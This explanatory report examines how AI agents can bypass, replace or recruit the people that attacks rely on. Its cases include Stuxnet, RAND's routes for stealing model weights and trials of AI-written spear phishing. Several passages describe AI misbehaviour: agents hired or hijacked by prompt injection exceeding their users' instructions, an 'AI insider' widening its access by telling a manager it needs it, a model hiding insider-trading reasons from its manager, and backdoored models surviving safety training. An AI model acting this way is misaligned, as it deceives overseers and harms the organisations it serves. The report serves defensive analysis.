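# How far AI systems can substitute for human intermediaries in security attacks

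## The people an attack depends on

Attacks on computer networks, companies and guarded facilities seldom depend on the planner alone. Somebody has to work at the keyboard, an employee has to open a door or give up a password, and a thief who wants money needs an account that can receive it. A *human intermediary* is any person other than the planner whose action or access an attack depends on. These people make an attack possible but also limit it, because they want payment and may go to the police. According to Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a core assumption of security planning is that attackers find helpers only through slow channels such as dark-web forums, encrypted messaging or personal contacts, and that this slowness limits the scale and speed of attacks that need somebody physically present.

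Artificial intelligence could loosen that limit, either by doing the helpers' work or by finding and instructing helpers faster than a person could. The systems involved are mostly *AI agents*. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own) that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, to pursue a goal over many steps. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write that from 2020 onward, new techniques, including tool use, turned models that only gave answers into systems that act. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example that older systems could name the best train from Paris to London, while an agent can book the ticket.

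### Five roles

The *operator* carries out the technical steps of an intrusion. Operators contribute skill and attention, reading what a network returns and deciding what to try next. Because this work requires neither a body nor a legal name, it is the natural place for software to take over. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, said in September that malicious actors are using AI to automate the course of an intrusion.

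The *deceived target* is usually an employee, sometimes a customer or supplier, who is tricked into giving up something the attacker wants. This person contributes legitimate access and existing trust in colleagues and superiors. Manipulating people into giving access, information or money is called *social engineering*, though official definitions differ in scope. Some definitions in NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The wording in NIST's current identity guidelines adds unauthorised access and fraud, and makes gaining the victim's trust part of the method. The international standard quoted in SNIA's *social engineering*, from a data storage trade association, also covers getting people to perform actions. The wider definition is more useful because many attacks need the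 target to do something, such as approve a payment, rather than reveal information. *Phishing* is social engineering by deceptive digital message. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to one recipient, and *vishing* is phishing by voice call.

An *insider* is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, or whom an outsider induces to misuse it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a broad definition that includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who no longer have access. CISA also counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so an employee who falls for a phishing email can be both an insider and a deceived target. Unlike the deceived target, the typical insider knows that the act is a misuse. Insiders can do great damage without technical skill because of their level of access, as Lohn (2025)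 notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, and a foreign state or an ideological group may recruit them.

Companies now give software this kind of access too. An *AI insider* is an AI system with legitimate access to an organisation's systems that acts against the organisation, either on its own or because someone has made it do so. The term goes beyond official usage. CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*, added material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. Rex Booth, head of information security at SailPoint, argues in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that AI agents operating within a company should count as insiders.

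An *accomplice* is any person who carries out part of an attack, *witting* if they know its purpose and *unwitting* if they do not. A *physical accomplice* enters a building, handles equipment or transports something. The *handler* is whoever recruits, instructs and pays an accomplice. An attack most clearly needs a physical accomplice when an *air gap* protects the target, meaning that the target computer or network has no physical connection to any outside network. The standard glossary entry for *air gap* specifies that data crosses it "only manually, under human control", for example when a person carries a disk across a room. TechTarget's *air gapping* also lists "logical" gaps, which rely on encryption and access rules within a shared network. An intruder who defeats those rules does not need a courier, because a logical gap leaves a network path in place.

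The last role is the *provider of identity or money services*, who lends a name, a document or a bank account, or who moves funds. Banks and some online platforms impose an *identity check*, which requires people to prove that they are a particular real person. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024) describes the corresponding process, "identity proofing", in which an applicant submits evidence of who they are to the organisation that will vouch for them. NIST says elsewhere that one purpose is to stop fraudulent attempts to reach services, data and assets. Software has no legal identity to prove. Krook points out that an agent which hires workers through a freelance platform first needs a user to hand over card details or account logins, so the user provides the money service in that arrangement.

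### Bypass, replacement and recruitment

Suppose a plan requires a password that only one accounts clerk knows. A flaw in the accounting software may let the attacker in without it. This is a *bypass*, substitution by a route that makes the person unnecessary. If the company has given an AI assistant the same access as the clerk, and the assistant acts against the company, it does the clerk's part itself, which is *replacement*. An AI system may also write to the clerk and get her to reveal the password. This is *recruitment*, in which an AI system obtains a person's help by payment, deception, persuasion or threat. The attack still depends on the clerk, but an AI system does the recruiting instead of a person.

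The same act can both replace one person and recruit another. A fraudulent call in a synthetic voice, for example, replaces the human caller and recruits the employee who answers.

"AI alone" is therefore an ambiguous description of an attack. An intrusion with no human operator may still depend on an employee who believed a message or a courier who carried a disk for a fee. Krook's claim that fairly simple agents can already commit physical crimes depends entirely on the agents hiring people, because the agents have no bodies. Mehta and Deshkumar likewise describe a hiring platform as removing the human recruiter from the chain, but the hired workers remain. A bypass, by contrast, may involve no AI, since human intruders exploited software flaws long before language models existed.

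A person whom an AI system tries to recruit can hesitate, refuse or report the approach, and training may make these responses more likely. Defenders can't rely on them if the system bypasses employees.

### Who set the goal, and who took part

People who call an attack autonomous may mean that no human took part in carrying it out, or that no human chose its goal. Either can be true without the other. A person can pick a victim, start an agent and take no further part. An agent given a lawful task can also exceed its instructions and pay several people to carry out parts of an attack that no human chose.

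Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, needed to separate these matters in order to ask when a civilian hacker counts as taking a direct part in a war. They propose a five-level scale for how much a human fixes at the moment of launch:

1. the target, the method and every step of execution
2. the target and the class of method
3. the target only
4. a scope, within which the system selects particular targets
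5. an objective, with targets, methods and execution left to the system

How much a human approves during the run is separate from how detailed the instructions are. A hacker may give an agent a loose assignment and confirm each action, or may write a complete plan and let it run without supervision. Saito and colleagues expect human approval to become a weaker safeguard as AI systems get better at generating and framing the options the human sees.

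Landmines and computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, already work without a human present, but they carry out decisions that a person made beforehand. An agent at the fifth level makes those decisions after the person has left, using information it has gathered on its own.

Who set the goal of an attack must be established with separate evidence. Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish three cases. A human may use automation to commit abuse, an agent may act in ways its user neither foresaw nor approved, or an outsider may hijack an agent through *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. In a hijacking, the goal comes from a human other than the agent's owner. On the hiring platform they studied, they found direct evidence of humans using automation for abuse, suggestive evidence of agents acting in ways their users neither foresaw nor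 approved, and no evidence of hijacking.

Recruitment complicates legal responsibility. Saito and colleagues set aside the case in which an AI system persuades or misleads a person into causing harm, because that person remains the immediate cause and the existing test of causation in the law of war still works. Krook finds a harder problem in criminal law. English law treats an unwitting helper as an "innocent agent", a kind of instrument, and holds whoever arranged the act responsible. If the arranger is software that exceeded its user's instructions, there may be nobody to convict.

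### A theft of files, step by step

Security analysts commonly divide an intrusion into stages. A model from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives", and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) builds on it. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists fourteen, including initial access, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and exfiltration (taking data out). Both lists describe what the intruder does, and neither has a separate entry for collecting money. Five broader steps are enough to examine who does what.

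In the following invented case, a thief wants the design files of a mid-sized engineering firm and intends to demand payment for their return.

| Step | Person usually involved | Bypass | Replacement by AI | Recruitment by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on staff | Operator | A form of attack that needs no knowledge of particular employees | An agent collects and summarises public information | An insider answers questions about colleagues |
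| First entry | Deceived target or insider | A software flaw admits the intruder | An AI insider supplies the access | A message or call wins over an employee |
| Movement through the network | Operator | Malicious software follows rules that its author wrote in advance | An agent studies what it finds and picks the next move | A hired specialist does the work |
| Removal of data | Operator, plus a physical accomplice if the files lie behind an air gap | The thief settles for copies on a connected machine | An agent selects the files and sends them out, where a connection exists | An employee or courier carries the files out |
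| Collection of money | Provider of identity or money services | A payment route has no identity check | An AI system passes the check with forged evidence | A person lends an account or a name |

Researching staff is probably the easiest of these steps to hand over to AI, because it is mostly reading. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that agents make this research so cheap that smaller firms are no longer protected by being too unimportant to study. It also says the immediate danger lies in scale and credibility, not necessarily in fully autonomous attacks.

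Which substitution the attacker chooses for first entry determines whether any employee is involved, so two thefts with the same result can differ completely in how they depend on people. Once the thief is inside, the work is again the operator's. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that an agent can examine the network it has entered, find what is valuable and adapt to the particular victim. The paper notes that human attackers found such tailoring too expensive and instead used generic methods such as ransomware, malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

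Whether an AI system can remove data and collect money depends more on how the firm and the banks have set up their systems than on how capable the AI is. An agent can send out design files stored on an ordinary server, but someone has to carry them out if they are behind an air gap. Forged evidence may get an AI system through an identity check, but the system still has no legal identity, and a stricter check can expose the forgery.

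Rodriguez and colleagues define a *bottleneck* as a stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. They look for bottlenecks in records of past breaches and in experts' estimates of cost, and they argue that the main risk from AI is that it makes formerly expensive stages cheap. The need for a human intermediary can also be a bottleneck. A thief who has automated four of the five steps in a theft still depends on an intermediary if the fifth requires a bank account in a real person's name, although fewer people now know about the theft.

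### What different kinds of evidence can show

A test shows what an AI system can do only under the test's conditions. Rodriguez and colleagues list several types of test, including self-contained hacking puzzles, studies of whether people perform better with AI help, and exercises on a *cyber range*, a simulated network on which researchers try out attacks. They warn that defenders cannot directly infer what to do from a high score on one skill. Spear-phishing trials have a similar limit, because a recipient's click does not by itself complete a theft. Results also become outdated quickly. In early 2025, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues set, but that result is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

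An incident shows that something happened at least once. Somebody has to notice it, and investigators then have to work out which decisions a person made and which an AI system made. Large collections of cases give a broader view. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, which show the stages where attackers want help, though the attempts did not necessarily succeed. People who have worked in criminal operations can describe in interviews a division of labour that no test reproduces, but their accounts depend on how much they remember and how candid they are.

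A market measurement shows which tasks someone will pay for, at what price, and how many people apply, but not who is behind the offer. Mehta and Deshkumar examined listings on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people. They caution that a person may have posted a listing through a programming interface, while an automated program can post through an ordinary browser and pass for a human customer.

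## Attacks that need physical or inside access

Besides air-gapped systems, targets that can't be reached over a network include equipment with no computer controlling it and knowledge that exists only in an employee's head. Attackers also send people into buildings for convenience. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, mentions thieves who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed devices that record keystrokes to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A more skilled intruder might have collected the same passwords remotely, so the case does not prove that the attack required physical access.

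### Stuxnet and its carrier

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz nuclear complex by attacking their industrial control systems. Observers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, it reportedly infected hundreds of thousands of devices and physically damaged hundreds of machines.

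Because of the air gap, the attackers could not send the software to Natanz from abroad, so somebody had to take it inside. An operator abroad also could not count on controlling it afterwards, so its developers had to make most decisions in advance. AI might loosen the second constraint. A language model small enough to travel with the software could study the isolated network and choose its next move there, as an operator would. Somebody would still have to take the software inside, and the largest models would be awkward to bring in because they require terabytes of storage, according to RAND.

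Public knowledge of the carrier comes from journalists, whose accounts conflict. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News report that the planners set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into Natanz and first had to attack five vendors. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's machine. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant had separately reported that Dutch intelligence recruited the infiltrator. According to NL Times' *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge*, people at that time believed he was an Iranian engineer.

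In January 2024, after a two-year investigation and interviews with dozens of people, de Volkskrant identified him as Erik van Sabben, a 36-year-old Dutchman who worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai. The AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, allegedly recruited him in 2005 after American and Israeli agencies asked for help. He had a technical background, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. One of the newspaper's sources said the software entered Natanz on a water pump that van Sabben installed. He died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack.

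Nobody has officially confirmed the pump story. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, spoke to de Volkskrant but could not confirm it because the information is still classified. Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet in depth, objects that a water pump cannot carry a copy of the malware. SecurityWeek leaves open whether the attackers used the pump, a USB drive or both.

It is also uncertain how much van Sabben knew. Cyber Daily, citing the Dutch investigation, reports that he and the AIVD knew the operation would delay Iran's nuclear programme but did not know the specifics. That would make him a witting accomplice, at least to the operation's purpose. SecurityWeek is more cautious about what he understood, and adds that his family remembered him seeming to panic around the time of the attack. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes a separate dispute over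 how much the Dutch services knew and whether they properly informed ministers or parliament.

The accounts agree that a recruited person with an ordinary reason to be at Natanz took the software in. This is plausible but rests largely on unnamed sources. Hayden reportedly told one of those sources that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop, a figure that security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubt. Even if it cost far less, a very expensive piece of software would have depended on one man's access to a building.

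Other attackers have crossed air gaps without recruiting anyone. RAND cites a study in which the security company ESET examined 17 families of malicious software that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. All had suspected links to states, and almost half ran automatically once somebody inserted the device. Any employee who moves files as part of the job can be the carrier. In 2008 malicious software entered the US Department of Defense from a USB device that somebody had found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. Air gaps can also leak by accident. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks register about 300 unintended communications a year, though RAND does not say how many networks that figure covers.

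An attacker who waits for a lapse of this kind doesn't need a handler, because nobody has to find, persuade or pay the carrier. But the attacker has less control, since the lapse may come years late or on the wrong machine.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

In 2024, RAND studied how a company could keep thieves from copying an advanced AI model's *weights*, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions. The problem is a useful threat model here because RAND considered every route to the weights, including those that don't involve hacking. It interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and identified 38 routes in nine categories. RAND included a route if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought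 it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

Seven of the 38 routes involve unauthorised physical access, from walking up to a server to a military takeover of the site. Another five come under human intelligence:

- bribes and other forms of cooperation
- extortion
- placing a candidate in a job
- gaining financial or legal leverage over the organisation
- access that the organisation's own leaders approve

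These 12 routes are a little under a third of the list. The share is only a rough guide to how often an attacker needs a person. RAND classifies social engineering under stolen credentials and crossing air gaps under network access, although both usually involve somebody inside. Conversely, one of the physical routes is defeating digital locks and cameras, which an operator may be able to do remotely, although somebody must still enter the building.

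RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper limit of that attacker's resources | Added measures for people and premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Guarded data centres; restricted, logged visits |
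| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | A programme against insider threats; sweeps for unauthorised devices; tests of physical security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage of weights; a ban on devices nearby; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

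In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also warned that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software defences is still vulnerable to a burglar or an engineer who takes a bribe.

RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates at SL3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although a disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise than a syndicate. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

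AI could also make RAND's scale less accurate. RAND assumes that an attacker with a state's hacking skill also has a state's ability to place people in jobs and send them into buildings, which it describes as a simplification. A small group with very capable AI agents might one day hack like a class-four attacker while having no more recruiters, couriers or legal cover than a class-two attacker. For a company that expects such attackers, the measures against human and physical attacks would hold up better than the digital measures at the same level.

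The levels rest on expert judgement about which attackers can use which attack routes. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on human sources, physical access and supply chains, which academics study less and fewer attackers attempt. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so a list built from public cases probably understates the advanced routes.

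Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They keep the five classes of attacker and raise the number of routes to 44. They classify 16 of these routes (36%) as human intelligence or physical access, compared with 32% in the earlier study. The additions include former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs with $1,000.

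The difference comes mostly from what is being stolen. Weights fill large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, whereas a training technique may fit into one conversation. An attacker who wants the technique can therefore use almost any researcher who talks too freely. The small size also helps a remote intruder, who only has to find one document or chat message instead of moving terabytes out unnoticed. So the 2026 study shows that AI developers' secrets can leak through more people than their weights can, not that stealing the secrets depends more on human intermediaries.

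### One hard step in a chain

Simple arithmetic shows how far one bottleneck can hold back an attack that needs every step to succeed. Suppose a plan has four remote steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, and one physical step with a chance of 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they show the structure. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.033

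or about 3.3%. An AI system that carried out all four remote steps perfectly would raise this to 5%, and no further improvement in hacking could push it higher. Doubling the chance of the physical step to 0.10 would do more, even with the remote steps left as they were, because the whole would then succeed 6.6% of the time.

The argument describes a ceiling on the plan's chance of success, so attackers who start far below it can still gain a lot. If each remote step works half the time, the plan succeeds about 0.3% of the time. Raising the success rate of those steps to 90% makes the plan roughly ten times as likely to succeed. AI that improves only the remote work would therefore help a less skilled attacker much more than a state that already does this work well.

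The multiplication also treats the 0.05 for the physical step as fixed, but better research on a site could raise it by revealing which contractor visits on which day. With a 3.3% chance at each of 20 similar targets, and no attempt affecting the others, the chance of at least one success is about 49%. In practice attempts do affect one another, because guards who catch one courier will warn other sites and may get the courier to talk. A failed remote attempt usually sets the attacker back less.

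The strongest reply is that attackers can often avoid the physical step. Lohn lists standard arguments for each side, including that attackers must penetrate all defences, which favours defenders, and that they choose whom to strike, which favours attackers. Few organisations put their valuable data behind an air gap, and some cannot. RAND notes that companies sell access to their AI models over the internet, which limits how far they can isolate the weights. There may also be a second, poorly guarded copy of the same data. If attackers can replace the physical step with a remote one that works 20% of the time, the plan's chance of success rises from 3.3% to about 13%, and better hacking then makes a meaningful difference.

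Public records also suggest that most breaches involve no physical element. RAND reports that almost 12% of the more than 20,000 breaches that US government bodies have made public involved one. These were ordinary breaches, though, so the figure is weak evidence about the best-protected sites.

The strength of the reply therefore depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who wants money can move on to a firm with weaker defences, but the planners of Stuxnet wanted to stop particular centrifuges in a particular building, so they could not switch targets. If AI makes remote intrusion easy, owners of valuable systems will also have more reason to isolate them, as RAND already recommends at its upper security levels, and more attacks would then require physical access.

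### Robots and drones

A machine that could enter a building and handle equipment would replace the physical accomplice. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), Paul Martin, a specialist in personnel security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute regard physical reach as a significant difference between people and AI systems, at least for now. They write that most AI systems can affect objects only through something else, such as a power plant's control system, but that the gap is shrinking rapidly as robots and drones improve. They cite no trial in this passage, so their view is better read as an informed expectation than as a finding.

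A well-known example of a robot influencing events on its own falls far short of showing that a robot could carry out a break-in. In a Shanghai showroom, a small robot got twelve larger ones to leave their stations by asking about their working hours and inviting them to come home with it. It moved about and talked to other machines where robots were on display, but it did not get past a guard or find its way through an unknown building.

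To replace Van Sabben, who reportedly carried Stuxnet into Natanz, a machine would have to get permission to enter, find the right equipment, install something on it and leave without raising suspicion. A demonstration of a robot opening doors or handling tools is relevant to finding the equipment and installing something on it, but only if the robot had not learned the building beforehand and nobody was controlling it remotely. It is not evidence that a robot could get permission to enter or leave without raising suspicion. Van Sabben's job gave him a reason to be at Natanz, which an unfamiliar robot would lack. A drone can avoid the gate, but a person or machine must still connect a device to the right computer.

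An attacker could more plausibly use a machine that the organisation has already let in. RAND points out that the people who clean or maintain a room can be as useful to an attacker as those who run its computers, and the same would be true of a cleaning robot with a network connection. An attacker who took control of it would not need to bring a robot into the building. It could do little, because a machine built to sweep floors cannot plug in a cable, but it might let the attacker see screens and papers.

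One advantage of a robot over a hired courier is that it cannot confess. Guards who seize it can still examine its parts and memory, which may lead back to the owner. Until machines can do the four tasks at an unfamiliar site, a planner with no people of their own will find it easier to hire somebody.

### The AI insider

Many attacks require inside access but not physical presence. An attacker who controls an AI insider with permission to read a firm's design archive does not need to bribe or persuade an employee with the same permission to betray the firm.

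Martin and Mercer have set out the idea in three related publications, which make one line of argument and should not be counted as three independent confirmations. The first, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, is a commentary published in January 2025 by RUSI, a defence institute in London. It takes the definition of an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and replaces "person" with "entity". A longer paper followed, *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), and the journal article came out in October 2025.

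The article compares human and AI insiders on a series of characteristics. Five of them come from case histories of people:

- *Intentionality* is the degree to which the insider means to do the harmful act. For a language model, Martin and Mercer look instead to its design, its instructions, or behaviour that emerges without either.
- *External influence* separates insiders who act for themselves from those whom an outsider directs.
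- *Covertness* is how well the insider hides the act.
- *Timing* asks whether the harmful tendency arose before or after the insider joined.
- *Access* is how much the insider can reach without having to obtain further permissions.

An AI insider may have more access than a human one. Organisations deploy AI systems because these systems process large volumes of data quickly, so Martin and Mercer expect them to see much more information than the average employee. Employees also tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs, because nobody cancels the old ones. An AI system could accumulate permissions too, for instance by telling a manager that it cannot finish its task without wider access.

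The timing of the compromise matters most for isolated networks, because an attacker outside an air gap cannot send instructions to an assistant on the inside. Martin and Mercer describe how an attacker could instead arrange for an organisation to acquire an AI system that already has harmful tendencies. The organisation's own staff would unwittingly install it, much like employees who carry in an infected drive, so the attacker would not need a courier of the kind Stuxnet reportedly had. Sabotage would not require anything to come back out, but theft would be harder because the stolen data would still have to cross the gap.

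Evidence that AI insiders already exist is thin. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer offer four examples but cast doubt on most of them. The first is the robot in the showroom. In the second, a language model in a test traded on an inside tip, although its instructions indicated that management disapproved, and then hid its reasons from its manager. Martin and Mercer suggest that the disapproval had no bearing on how the model pursued its goal of making money. In the third, researchers deliberately trained models to behave maliciously from a certain date and found that later safety training did not remove the behaviour. In the fourth, models playing blackjack departed from fair play when their instructions left randomness implicit, but mostly played fairly when given an explicit choice. None of the four involves an attacker using a company's own assistant to rob it. Martin and Mercer reply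 that few cases have surfaced because nobody is looking for them, which is a fair warning against complacency but not evidence that such cases exist.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a related route in their 2026 list: the leakage of secrets through programming assistants. An accidental leak is a weaker case than an assistant that acts for an attacker, but its inclusion suggests that security specialists have begun to count such tools among the ways into a system.

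### Where the comparison with human insiders fails

Martin and Mercer warn against taking the analogy too literally. Personnel security depends heavily on what people want and fear. Employers look for debts, grudges and divided loyalties, and the threat of prison deters some who are tempted. An AI system has no salary to supplement or career to lose. Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable, and there is no agreement on who should answer for it if not. Deterrence would have to work on the people who build, deploy or subvert the system.

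Warning signs also carry over poorly from human employees to AI systems. Despite more than a century of research on human behaviour, specialists still struggle to name reliable early signs of trouble in employees, and they know far less about what outward signs a compromised language model would show. An assistant that follows a planted instruction may keep doing its ordinary work, with no change of mood for a colleague to notice.

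RUSI's commentary predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, because they can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns. The later article gives a reason to doubt this. Testers can quickly run a very large number of automated trials on a language model, far more than an employer could run on a human employee. Such trials help only if they include the conditions that trigger the harmful behaviour, and a model that misbehaves from a certain date could pass every test before then. Whether the benefits of testing will outweigh the AI's advantages in avoiding detection is an open question.

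Some personnel security measures can also be applied to AI assistants. RUSI's commentary divides them into checks before an organisation grants trust, monitoring afterwards, and the governance that supports both. The most direct measure is to limit what the assistant can access. An employer can withdraw an assistant's access to last year's project files and clear its stored notes, whereas an engineer would still remember the project. Martin and Mercer recommend restricting and auditing access for both people and AI systems, but caution that access controls are never completely secure and that a determined insider can usually get round them.

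## Experiments on phishing, voice calls and persuasion

An attacker without a compromised AI assistant inside an organisation or a courier to send there will often try to get an employee to help unknowingly. Researchers have tested how well AI systems do this in brief contacts: a single email or text message, a phone call, or a chat of about 15 minutes. Several of these trials did not have people attempt the same task under the same conditions, so they do not show how well an AI system replaces a human writer or caller.

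### The spear-phishing trial of 2024

In 2023, human experts still wrote much more effective phishing emails than AI did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reported that emails written by GPT-4 got 30% to 44% of recipients to click a link, compared with 69% to 79% for emails written with the V-Triad, a set of expert guidelines for making deceptive messages credible and relevant. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found that AI and human experts performed equally well.

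The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers stated their affiliation and field, and signed up to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that a server would record clicks. They then randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups.

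| Group | Who wrote the email | How far it was personalised | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic control | Researchers, adapting an existing spam email | Hardly; it mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | People following the V-Triad and standard principles of influence | One email for the whole group, aimed at students and researchers | 54% |
| Fully automated | An AI tool | A separate email for each person, based on their work and interests | 54% |
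| AI with human help | The same tool, with a person free to correct it | A separate email for each person | 56% |

The tool searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote the email from it. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The participants had supplied their affiliation and field, so an attacker who had only a name would probably do worse. In the group with human help, a person edited 48% of the emails, mostly by changing a word or two, and corrected the research for 8%.

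The trial did not compare writing skill on equal terms, because the AI wrote to individuals while the experts wrote one message for about 25 people from different disciplines. When participants later explained their reactions, about 40% of those in the AI groups said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. Experts who had researched each recipient might have done better. But few attackers would pay for that much expert time, so the shared email may fairly represent the work that AI would replace.

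The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the 95% confidence interval around a 54% click rate runs from roughly 35% to 71%. The true difference between the AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The trial is therefore good evidence that a tailored email gets more clicks than a generic one, but weak evidence that AI performs "on par" with experts. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates from the same 101 people, so it is not a replication.

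### What automation saves

When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per person. The tool needed no human time and cost about four cents per email. To estimate whether such a campaign would pay, Heiding and colleagues built a simple model:

profit per email = (m × p × q) − (w × t) − C

Here *m* is the money from one successful victim, *p* the chance of a click and *q* the chance that a click leads to money. The costs depend on the hourly wage *w* that the attacker could earn elsewhere, the human time *t* spent on each email, and a fixed cost *C* for sending it and running the AI. In the model, *m* is $136, an industry estimate, and *t* is one minute for an automated email and 30 minutes for an expert one.

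With *q* at 2.35%, an automated email brings in an expected $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72, and costs five cents. An attacker who sends 60 an hour makes about $95 an hour after subtracting that cost and the average Russian hourly wage of $5.47. An expert's email brings in practically the same amount, but an expert who writes two an hour earns about $2 an hour less than that wage. Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make phishing large audiences up to 50 times more profitable. They also estimate that developing the tool would cost about $16,000, so an attacker would need roughly 10,000 targets to break even.

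These figures depend heavily on *q*, which nobody measured. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used the rate at which visitors to legitimate marketing sites become customers. That rate varies by industry, and the break-even point ranges from about 2,900 to 54,000 targets between the highest and lowest rates. The model also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, which Heiding and colleagues acknowledge probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is. That work includes using the stolen access and moving the proceeds, and an attacker may still need an operator or somebody's bank account to do it.

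Another assumption favours the AI. In the model, the expert spends 30 minutes on every email, although in the trial one email went to the whole group. Spread over 25 recipients, that is 1.2 minutes each, and the same formula then gives the expert about $81 an hour, not far below the AI's $95. Heiding and colleagues reply that a shared email would not work on a large and varied audience. That is plausible, but it means the saving comes from tailoring messages to many different people, since a capable human writer is already cheap for a small group with common interests.

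### Older adults and whole organisations

Later trials produced much lower click rates. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, and 12 of the 268 emails (4.5%) succeeded. The paper describes these people as "successfully compromised", but this means only that they clicked, since the link led to a page explaining the study.

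The 11% doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than the university volunteers of 2024. The emails came from shared templates instead of individual research, and no group received messages written by a person. Heiding and Lermen also suspect that their volunteers were unusually cautious, because they knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within days. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

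*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on organisations. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its awareness training. Starting with only email addresses, an automated process searched the web for each address, summarised what it found about the person and wrote a message. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI's personalised emails drew clicks from 10.0% and cost about three cents each, while emails personalised by hand drew clicks from 24.2%.

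In the larger trial, humans were more than twice as effective as AI. One reason the result differs from 2024 is that the human writers addressed individual recipients, which the earlier experts did not. Czybik and colleagues also limited the AI by using only freely available models on their own hardware, reading only the first five search results, and doing little to optimise the messages. They present 10.0% as a conservative lower bound for what an attacker could achieve. The trial therefore shows that not every AI system matches a careful human writer, but we can't infer from it how the strongest models of late 2026 would compare.

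Their process also needed public information about the recipients, which it could find for only 3,310 of them, or 43%. People with a low to medium amount of this information clicked most often.

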